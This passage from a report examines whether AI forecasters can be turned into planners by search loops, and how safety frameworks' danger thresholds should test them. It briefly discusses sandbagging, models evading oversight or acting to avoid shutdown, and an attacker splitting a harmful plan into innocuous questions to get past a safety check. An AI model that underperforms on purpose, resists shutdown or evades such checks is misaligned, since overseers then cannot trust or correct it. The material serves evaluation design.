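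Wang and colleagues also describe a live test in which six leading models each traded with $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money. In another study they cite, training a model to predict more accurately made its trading returns worse. FutureSearch and Preseen have made profits, so losses aren't inevitable, but these two companies may be exceptions that became known because they made money.

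One experiment compared five rules for using the same forecasts. The researchers took a few dozen live trading decisions that their program had made on Polymarket and replayed them under each rule.

| Rule | Return |
|---|---|
| Bet $10 whenever the forecast is above the price | −10.7% |
| Same bets, with larger stakes for larger differences | −55.5% |
| Bet $10 only if the difference is more than 5 points | −9.3% |
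| Bet $10 after checks on data, confidence and risk | −4.7% |
| Same checks, with stakes that depend on the odds and the forecast | +15.9% |

The second rule did worst because it bet the most money where the forecaster disagreed most with the market, and those forecasts were the most likely to be wrong. The last rule also bets more on larger differences, but only after the checks have removed many of the worst forecasts.

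These forecasts were bad, so this result doesn't show that good forecasts lose money. Their Brier score was 0.329, worse than answering 50% every time. In an earlier set of 90 bets selected by the same program, the forecasts scored 0.188, and betting $10 on each would have returned 10.9%. Better forecasts may well have helped, although the two sets contain different events and both are small. Wang and colleagues show more convincingly that the same forecasts can lead to very different results, depending on the few lines of code that act on them.

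Weather forecasts have the same advantage as bets, since covering the vines doesn't change the chance of frost. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared a machine-learning weather model with a conventional one on several decisions that depend on the weather. The model that scored better on the usual accuracy measures didn't reliably lead to better decisions, and the models' ranking could change even between similar decisions. A vine grower needs to know whether the temperature will fall below zero and gains nothing from a model that distinguishes 24 degrees from 26. So even when a decision can't affect the weather, which forecast errors matter depends on the decision.

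### Agents that receive forecasts

A forecast can also fail to help because the recipient uses it badly. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on computer office work and simulated household tasks, with a language model forecasting whether an agent's next action would break a safety rule. In one condition the agents could ask for a forecast, and in another a predicted violation blocked the action until the agent revised it. The table gives the office-work results as a safety score followed by a task-completion score, both out of 100.

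| Agent | No forecasts | Optional forecasts | Forecasts can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77 / 84 | 73 / 84 | 85 / 82 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70 / 88 | 70 / 88 | 72 / 88 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64 / 86 | 63 / 84 | 75 / 77 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73 / 90 | 75 / 83 | 78 / 85 |

Optional forecasts made two of the four agents slightly less safe. Blocking made all four safer, but two completed noticeably less work, and the agents used over six times as much computation. In the household tasks, blocking raised Gemini's share of safely completed tasks from 20% to 33% but lowered GLM's from 28% to 21%.

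Some of these differences are probably noise. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never used the option to get a forecast, yet its rate of safe success was 27.5% without the option and 22% with it, so a difference of 5.5 points can arise even when no forecast is used.

In the most revealing test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecasts with worse and better ones. With Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised the safety score 3.5 points above its level with genuine forecasts, but the agent completed much less work. Completely inverting the forecasts gave the highest safety score, 90, but task completion fell to 14, and an agent that gets little done breaks few rules. They also first ran each action in a separate copy of the computer and gave the agent the real result. This should be better than any forecast, but safety stayed at about 85 and completion fell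 from 82 to 78.

So better foresight about the next step didn't lead this agent to better choices. This result is less discouraging for a search loop, which picks the action with the highest score and so can't ignore a forecast or misread it as reassurance. But many real systems let a language model read the predictions and decide, as the WebShop agent did, and those could fail in the same way. The forecasts also got worse further ahead. Several models missed many more of the risks that lay more than one action away, even when their overall accuracy hardly fell. Accuracy can stay high because most actions are harmless, so a forecaster that always predicts no harm is usually right.

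### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies a general forecaster's skill at predicting events while holding the proposer and the search fixed, and then measures how well the chosen actions turn out. Zhou and colleagues come closest, but their forecasters are specialists that take actions as input. *CivWorldBench* uses language models but lets them propose plans. The training audit in ALFWorld improved one model's predictions but did not use them in a separate search. The Diplomacy programs used a forecaster made for Diplomacy.

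The Freeciv set-up would suit the experiment. Researchers could take 200 saved games and write 20 possible actions for each, such as founding a city on the coast or making peace with a neighbour. They would then play out every action 50 times and record how often the civilisation reaches some goal. They would need to run these 200,000 simulated games only once, and could then test any number of forecasters on the same data. For each saved game, they would have the forecaster estimate how likely the goal is after each action, then look up the recorded result of the action it rates highest. The playouts would measure a forecaster's average result over those 200 games to within about one percentage point, which is precise enough to distinguish the gains of 1.6 and 4.5 points in the earlier bell-curve example.

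Event-forecasting skill is harder to vary on its own. Two language models with different Brier scores also differ in general knowledge and reasoning, so the better forecaster might choose better actions for reasons unrelated to forecasting. A cleaner test would be to train several copies of one model on increasing numbers of ordinary event questions, none of which name an action. If the copies with better Brier scores also pick better actions, event-forecasting skill itself is useful for planning. Measuring each copy's effect accuracy would show whether the training helps by improving effect accuracy.

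Search also depends on which candidate actions it is given. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) tested several methods of choosing among 16 possible movements for a robot. The best method succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 50.2% for random choice and 59.4% for a hypothetical perfect chooser. In 51 of the 64 situations, either all 16 movements succeeded or all 16 failed, so no forecaster could have changed the result.

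Freeciv's computer opponents follow fixed rules, so a good result might not carry over to dealing with people. A charity could run a similar test on people by writing 20 appeal letters and sending each to 1,000 randomly chosen households. It would then know how much each letter raised and could check which one each forecaster would have picked.

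## What a danger threshold should test

The objection to a danger threshold based on a model's forecasts about its own actions is that it would miss a model that forecasts badly about itself but well about everyone else, even though a search loop could turn that model into a planner.

The criticism holds for tests that cover only the model's own actions, but not for every test of forecasts about actions, because a search loop itself relies on action-conditional forecasts. A model that answers 50% to every question about its own letters may still forecast the effects of a lobbyist's letter very well, and a test that included actions by lobbyists, companies and governments would detect this.

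Changing the actor in the question works only when it doesn't matter much who acts. A $10,000 donation buys the same number of water-testing kits whoever makes it, but a letter from the governor has more influence than the same letter from a stranger. A test should therefore name the kind of actor who would carry out the plan. If people run the loop, that is usually a person or an organisation. If the worry is that a model will act on its own, for example to avoid being shut down by its operators, questions about its own actions make sense. Even then, a low score on those questions would be weak reassurance, because the model could instead predict what would happen if another AI system took the same step.

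### How to word the questions

These five questions look similar but measure different things.

| Question | What a good answer requires | Use in a search loop |
|---|---|---|
| Will the bill pass? | Event-forecasting skill | Can't rank actions |
| If a user wants the bill to pass, will you write to the chair? | Knowledge of the model's own habits | None |
| If you write to the chair, will the bill pass? | Knowledge of what the model's own letter would do | Ranks actions the model itself would take |
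| If a campaign group writes to the chair, will the bill pass? | Unclear, since groups that write may differ from those that don't | May mislead |
| If a coin toss makes a campaign group write to the chair, will the bill pass? | An interventional forecast | Ranks the group's actions |

A model that always refuses to write such letters could answer the question about its own habits perfectly just by predicting that it will refuse. An evaluator could not tell from that answer whether the model can plan.

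The coin toss rules out the possibility that the group wrote because it was in trouble or already had the chair's support. An evaluator should also ask for a forecast in which the coin toss stops the group from writing. The difference between the two forecasts is the predicted effect of the letter. Comparing forecasts with and without the coin toss is also a useful check. In the legislature where chairs met about bills that were likely to pass anyway, a good forecaster would give 74% for a bill that had a meeting and 50% for one that got its meeting by coin toss. A forecaster that gives 74% for both has learned how often bills with meetings pass, but not how much a meeting changes a bill's chances.

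Using several wordings also makes it harder for a model to hide its abilities. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) among the capabilities the company is studying. A model that does much worse on questions about "you" than on the same questions about "a contractor" may be sandbagging, or it may know little about itself. Either way, somebody building a loop would care about the better score.

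### Four forecasters and three thresholds

Suppose forecasters make two kinds of error. A situation error shifts all of a forecaster's answers about one bill by the same amount, while an effect error shifts only the answer about a single action. Situation errors are about 5 points for forecasters with high event skill and about 20 for those with low event skill. Effect errors are about 1 point for forecasters with high effect accuracy and 6 points for the others. These effect errors correspond to t = 1 and t = 6 in the bell-curve model, where a search over 100 candidates gained 4.5 and 1.6 points respectively.

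A forecaster counts as dangerous here if a search loop using it gains at least 3 points. An evaluator tries three thresholds:

- Event forecasting: flag the model if its Brier score on event questions is within 0.01 of a perfect forecaster's.
- Action-conditional forecasting: the same, but on questions that name an action.
- Decision value: flag the model if a standard search loop gains at least 3 points with it.

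The table shows how far each Brier score is from perfect, followed by the gain from search.

| Forecaster | Event forecasting | Action-conditional forecasting | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High event skill, high effect accuracy | 0.0025: flagged | 0.0026: flagged | 4.5: flagged |
| High event skill, low effect accuracy | 0.0025: false alarm | 0.0061: false alarm | 1.6: passes |
| Low event skill, high effect accuracy | 0.0400: missed | 0.0401: missed | 4.5: flagged |
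| Low event skill, low effect accuracy | 0.0400: passes | 0.0436: passes | 1.6: passes |

The action-conditional threshold misclassifies the same forecasters as the event-forecasting threshold. Naming an action in the question doesn't help much, because the Brier score still depends mostly on the situation error, which doesn't affect the choice of action. To work, a test of forecasts about actions has to score the predicted difference between taking the action and not taking it. The situation error then cancels out, leaving errors of 1 and 6 points, and any threshold between them sorts all four forecasters correctly.

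The decision-value threshold is right every time in the example because the example defines danger by the same number. A real version could fail if the standard loop had a poor proposer, since even the best forecaster would then gain little from the loop and pass as safe. Richens and colleagues' theorem also allows for a model whose knowledge shows only in its choices. All three thresholds would miss such a model, so an evaluator also has to let the model choose actions directly.

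The two mismatched forecasters in the table matter only if such models exist. In the simulated systems that Zhou and colleagues studied, the predictor that was better at predicting events was worse at predicting effects in about 18% of pairs. Those predictors were specialised programs, and the figure for general-purpose language models could be higher or lower.

### The case for and against a threshold on event forecasting

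Forecasts of events are easier to test than forecasts of what actions will cause. With true chances near 50%, about 130 resolved questions are enough to distinguish situation errors of 5 points from errors of 20. Distinguishing effect errors of 1 point from errors of 6 by ordinary Brier scores takes about 1,200 questions, even if the two forecasters agree about everything else. Testing effects also requires someone to randomize the actions, while every election and inflation report supplies event questions without an experiment.

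An event threshold could also give early warning. People can add a search loop, a better proposer or extra training after a developer has finished its tests, and the developer may never hear about it. If good event forecasting usually comes before good planning, the developer could treat an improving Brier score as a reason to look more closely before anybody builds the loop.

One objection is that false alarms would burden useful systems. Accurate forecasts help people order flu vaccines, prepare for floods and plan budgets. A threshold at the level of superforecasters would already have caught several AI systems by July 2026, including products used mainly to answer business questions. Strong safeguards are also expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs.

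*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, counts a skill as a dangerous capability only when it seriously weakens a barrier between a particular actor and a particular harm. The guide recommends measuring how much risk a model adds beyond the tools the actor already has, and checking whether the same skill also helps defenders. Event forecasting has trouble meeting this standard. Somebody who wants to manipulate a legislature can already consult prediction markets and hire superforecasters. They usually lack money, access and people who trust them, and a better forecast of whether a bill will pass supplies none of these. A forecast of which of a hundred bribes would succeed could help them, but that is an action-conditional forecast.

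*Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues for watching for AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Such action takes at least three things: predicting the world and especially people, social skills such as persuasion and building coalitions, and planning and gathering resources over years. Event forecasting covers only part of the first.

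The last objection is that general-purpose models can already plan when asked. GPT-6 Astra, without a search loop, wrote plans that cut costs in the simulated call centres by 6.8%. A developer with such a model can test its plans directly, so a threshold on its event forecasts would add little. The threshold could be more useful for specialised forecasters that can't write plans, but they are also the most likely to set off false alarms.

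Event forecasting therefore seems better suited to deciding which models need further tests than which need safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes a similar approach to other capabilities. Its "alert thresholds" are meant to show when a model may soon reach a dangerous level, so that the company can examine it before it does.

### Scientist AI

If forecasters aren't planners, it might be safer to build very capable forecasters than very capable agents. This is the idea behind Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes as an alternative to AI agents. Scientist AI would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. The paper suggests using it to speed up scientific research, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help develop more advanced AI safely.

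Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in more detail. It has three parts:

1. A preparation step separates facts from claims. If a company states that its product is safe, the training data records that the company made the statement, and whether the product is safe remains an open question.
2. A predictor learns to estimate how likely any statement is to be true, given the data. Its training never rewards an answer for what happens after somebody reads it.
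3. Ordinary code outside the predictor supplies whatever agency the system needs. This code, called the scaffold, calls the predictor and decides what to do with the answers.

Bengio and colleagues train their predictor on a fixed dataset that its answers can't change, so it has no incentive to steer decisions as the forecaster in the testimony example did.

Their safety argument addresses whether the predictor could still turn out dangerous. To cause a serious disaster, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If this took 20 particular wrong answers, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of occurring by accident, all 20 would occur together once in 10²⁰ cases. The training also doesn't favor that combination. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given assumptions about the training and about how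 rare such predictors are. The result depends heavily on those assumptions, since errors with a common cause would occur together far more often. They also state what the preparation step must achieve but don't give a finished method for it.

The argument covers only goals that might arise inside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and state that their guarantees do not rule out using the predictor as part of an agentic system. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, propose such a system, in which the scaffold develops plans and suggests actions, and the predictor forecasts their consequences. The 2025 proposal likewise includes turning probabilistic predictions into designs for experiments, which means choosing what to do. So the designers of the best-known passive forecaster accept that outside code can turn such a forecaster into a planner, and their safety case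 depends on keeping control of that code.

A Scientist AI would need high effect accuracy because, before it acts or releases an answer, it compares the chance of harm with the chance if it held back. Suppose a harm has a 1% chance if the system stays silent and a 2% chance if it answers. The odds roughly double, from 1:99 to 2:98, so their natural logarithm rises by 0.70. If the limit on that increase is 0.5, the system withholds the answer.

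The same forecasts would be useful to an attacker. In Lu and Bengio's example, the predictor estimates the chances that a software patch will fix a flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The safety code rejects patches that would probably interrupt the service. An attacker who obtained the predictor without this code could run a loop that searches for those patches. Someone using the complete system might also get around the check by splitting a harmful plan into many harmless-looking questions, although a check on the whole series might detect the plan.

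### Does the threshold belong to the model or the system?

In an online forum discussion, one participant claimed that acting on an oracle's advice in any way makes it an agent. Another replied that it depends on how its developers create it, because an agent chooses its outputs to bring about some result. An agent will change its answer if you plan to react differently, whereas a truthful oracle won't.

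The reply is convincing because the forecaster gave the saboteur in the water group the same honest figures as everyone else. An agent that wanted the bill to pass might have told him that testimony from residents was the surest way to defeat it.

But a search loop does have the property that makes agents worrying. If the farmers' association prepares an answer to the residents' testimony and the forecasts reflect this, the loop will switch to another way of passing the bill. The participant who defended oracles agreed that connecting one to the world through such a loop could in principle produce dangerous agency, but thought that merely asking an oracle for a plan was much less worrying. Another participant was less sure. In an intermediate case, somebody asks the oracle what code to put in a robot and installs whatever it answers.

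A danger threshold should apply to the model, even if the whole system is the planner. The same forecaster could be harmless in a weather app and dangerous in a loop with a highly capable proposer and a large bank account, but a developer can test only the systems it knows about, and anyone with access to the model can write a new loop in an afternoon. A threshold on the model covers all these systems, provided the evaluator tests the model inside a loop that an outsider could plausibly build.

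Companies already do something similar for other dangers. According to *Path to Astra*, when OpenAI decided that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, it judged what the model could do "with the right tools and access". Google DeepMind tries to test models with suitable scaffolding and computing power, to assess the systems that people will probably build with them. It also warns that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its evaluators do.

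The distinction matters more for choosing safeguards. For AI that speeds up AI research, Google DeepMind expects most of the benefit to come from models combined with workflows, not from the model alone. It counts this as a reason against the most expensive protections for the model's weights (the numbers that define it), since a thief would get only part of what makes the system powerful. By the same logic, protecting the forecaster's weights would do little good if a planner's strength came mostly from its proposer.

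Lu and Bengio treat the boundary of what is being evaluated as relative. Evaluators can examine a model alone, then the model with its scaffold, and so on outwards. For search loops, this would mean testing the forecaster before release and again when a company combines it with a much better proposer or gives the loop the power to act.

### What the rules require now

The official text closest to a forecasting threshold is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the European Union's AI Act. It lists "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" among the possible sources of large-scale risk. This item isn't limited to forecasts about a model's own actions, and a model's ability to reason about itself is listed separately.

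The item isn't a threshold, though, because it contains no test or score. It is one of 14 listed capabilities, alongside others such as processing images and using tools. The Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers who sign it use the list when they identify risks, then define their own levels of acceptable risk. A developer could consider forecasting and reasonably conclude that it needs no limit.

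The Code's rules on how to test are more helpful. As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises them, signatories must bring out a model's abilities with methods that match both its expected use and what potential misusers could do. Examples include scaffolding, tools and extra computing time. The European Commission also counts a model with access to different tools as a version of that model. If a plausible attacker would build a search loop, a developer that tests the forecaster only with single questions is arguably not following the Code.

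OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no forecasting threshold. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI is also studying several other capabilities, such as working autonomously over long periods, and it handles persuasion outside the framework. In May 2026, the company called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that by August OpenAI was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023, so the list may change.

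OpenAI adds a danger to its tracked areas only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Event forecasting is measurable, but it's hard to name a severe harm that follows from it alone. A planner built from a forecaster would be more likely to meet all five conditions.

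Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework has no forecasting threshold either. Its levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and a combination of stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that last level if it can discover and use relevant details of its own situation, and get around basic oversight, well enough that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control. This level is the nearest equivalent to a test of forecasts about the model's own actions, and the charge applies to it in part. It is sensible for a model that might turn against its developer, but a forecaster that knew nothing about its own situation would stay below it, however well it could plan for somebody else.

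METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares AI developers' policies, lists help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research as typical thresholds. Forecasting isn't among them. But the comparison uses a version of Anthropic's policy that has since been replaced, so we can't tell from it what the current policy contains.

### A workable test

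The experiments with games, call centres and robots suggest a test that would measure the danger more directly. The design below is an inference from those results, and someone would have to try it before basing safeguards on it.

1. **Build worlds with known effects.** Extend the proposed Freeciv experiment, with its 200 situations and its playouts of every action, to several simulated worlds, including some with opponents who respond. Include misleading records in the background documents, such as meetings that went only to popular bills, so that a forecaster that merely repeats past frequencies will choose badly.
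2. **Fix the proposer.** Give every model the same 20 candidate actions for each situation. The list should contain good, bad and strange ideas, and the evaluator should drop situations in which all 20 lead to the same result.
3. **Fix the query budget.** Allow five forecasts per action, average them, and take the action with the highest average. This makes 100 queries per situation, or 20,000 in total. At five minutes each, they would take about 17 hours with 100 running at a time.
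4. **Reword the questions.** Ask about the model itself, another AI system, a company, a private person and an unnamed actor, and state each time that a coin toss decided the action. Run the loop again with each wording by itself to see whether the model does badly only on questions about itself.
5. **Compare with a weak forecaster.** Run the same loop with a small, old model in place of the one under test.

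Comparison with a weak forecaster shows how much of the result comes from the new forecaster. Suppose the loop reaches its goal 48% of the time with the new model and 36% with the weak one, while a perfect choice from the same lists would succeed 60% of the time. The new model then achieves (48 − 36)/(60 − 36) = 50% of the possible improvement. If both loops succeeded 48% of the time, the new forecaster would have added nothing, and the success would be due to the list and the selection rule.

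The evaluator should judge the model by its best wording, because an attacker would look for that wording too. But the best of five results is partly luck, for the same reason that the best-looking action is usually overrated. So the evaluator should use half of the situations to choose the wording and the other half to score the model. If the difference between the two loops typically varies by 25 points between situations, the evaluator can estimate its average to within about 5 points from 100 situations. That is enough to detect a 12-point difference but not a 3-point one.

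Two extra runs would cover cases that a fixed list leaves out. In the first, the model under test writes the 20 candidates itself, as it would if someone used a general-purpose model for the whole loop. In the second, it reads the situation and chooses a plan directly, without giving any probabilities. If that plan works as well as the one from the loop, the developer can set a threshold on planning instead of forecasting. A system that only outputs probabilities can't do either run, so the standard loop is the right test for it.

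An evaluator with enough money should also repeat the test with ten times as many candidates, since outsiders may search harder. If the gain keeps rising, the standard test understates the danger. If the gain falls, the forecaster is probably making a few large errors that a longer search is more likely to find.

The test doesn't determine where to put the threshold. A model that achieves half of the possible improvement in a simulated legislature may do much worse with real legislators, who have private loyalties and long memories. Randomised trials with people, such as the charity letters suggested earlier, would show how well simulated scores predict results with real people. Until someone runs these trials, a high score is a good reason to examine a model's plans in the area of concern, but a weak reason to restrict every use of its forecasts.
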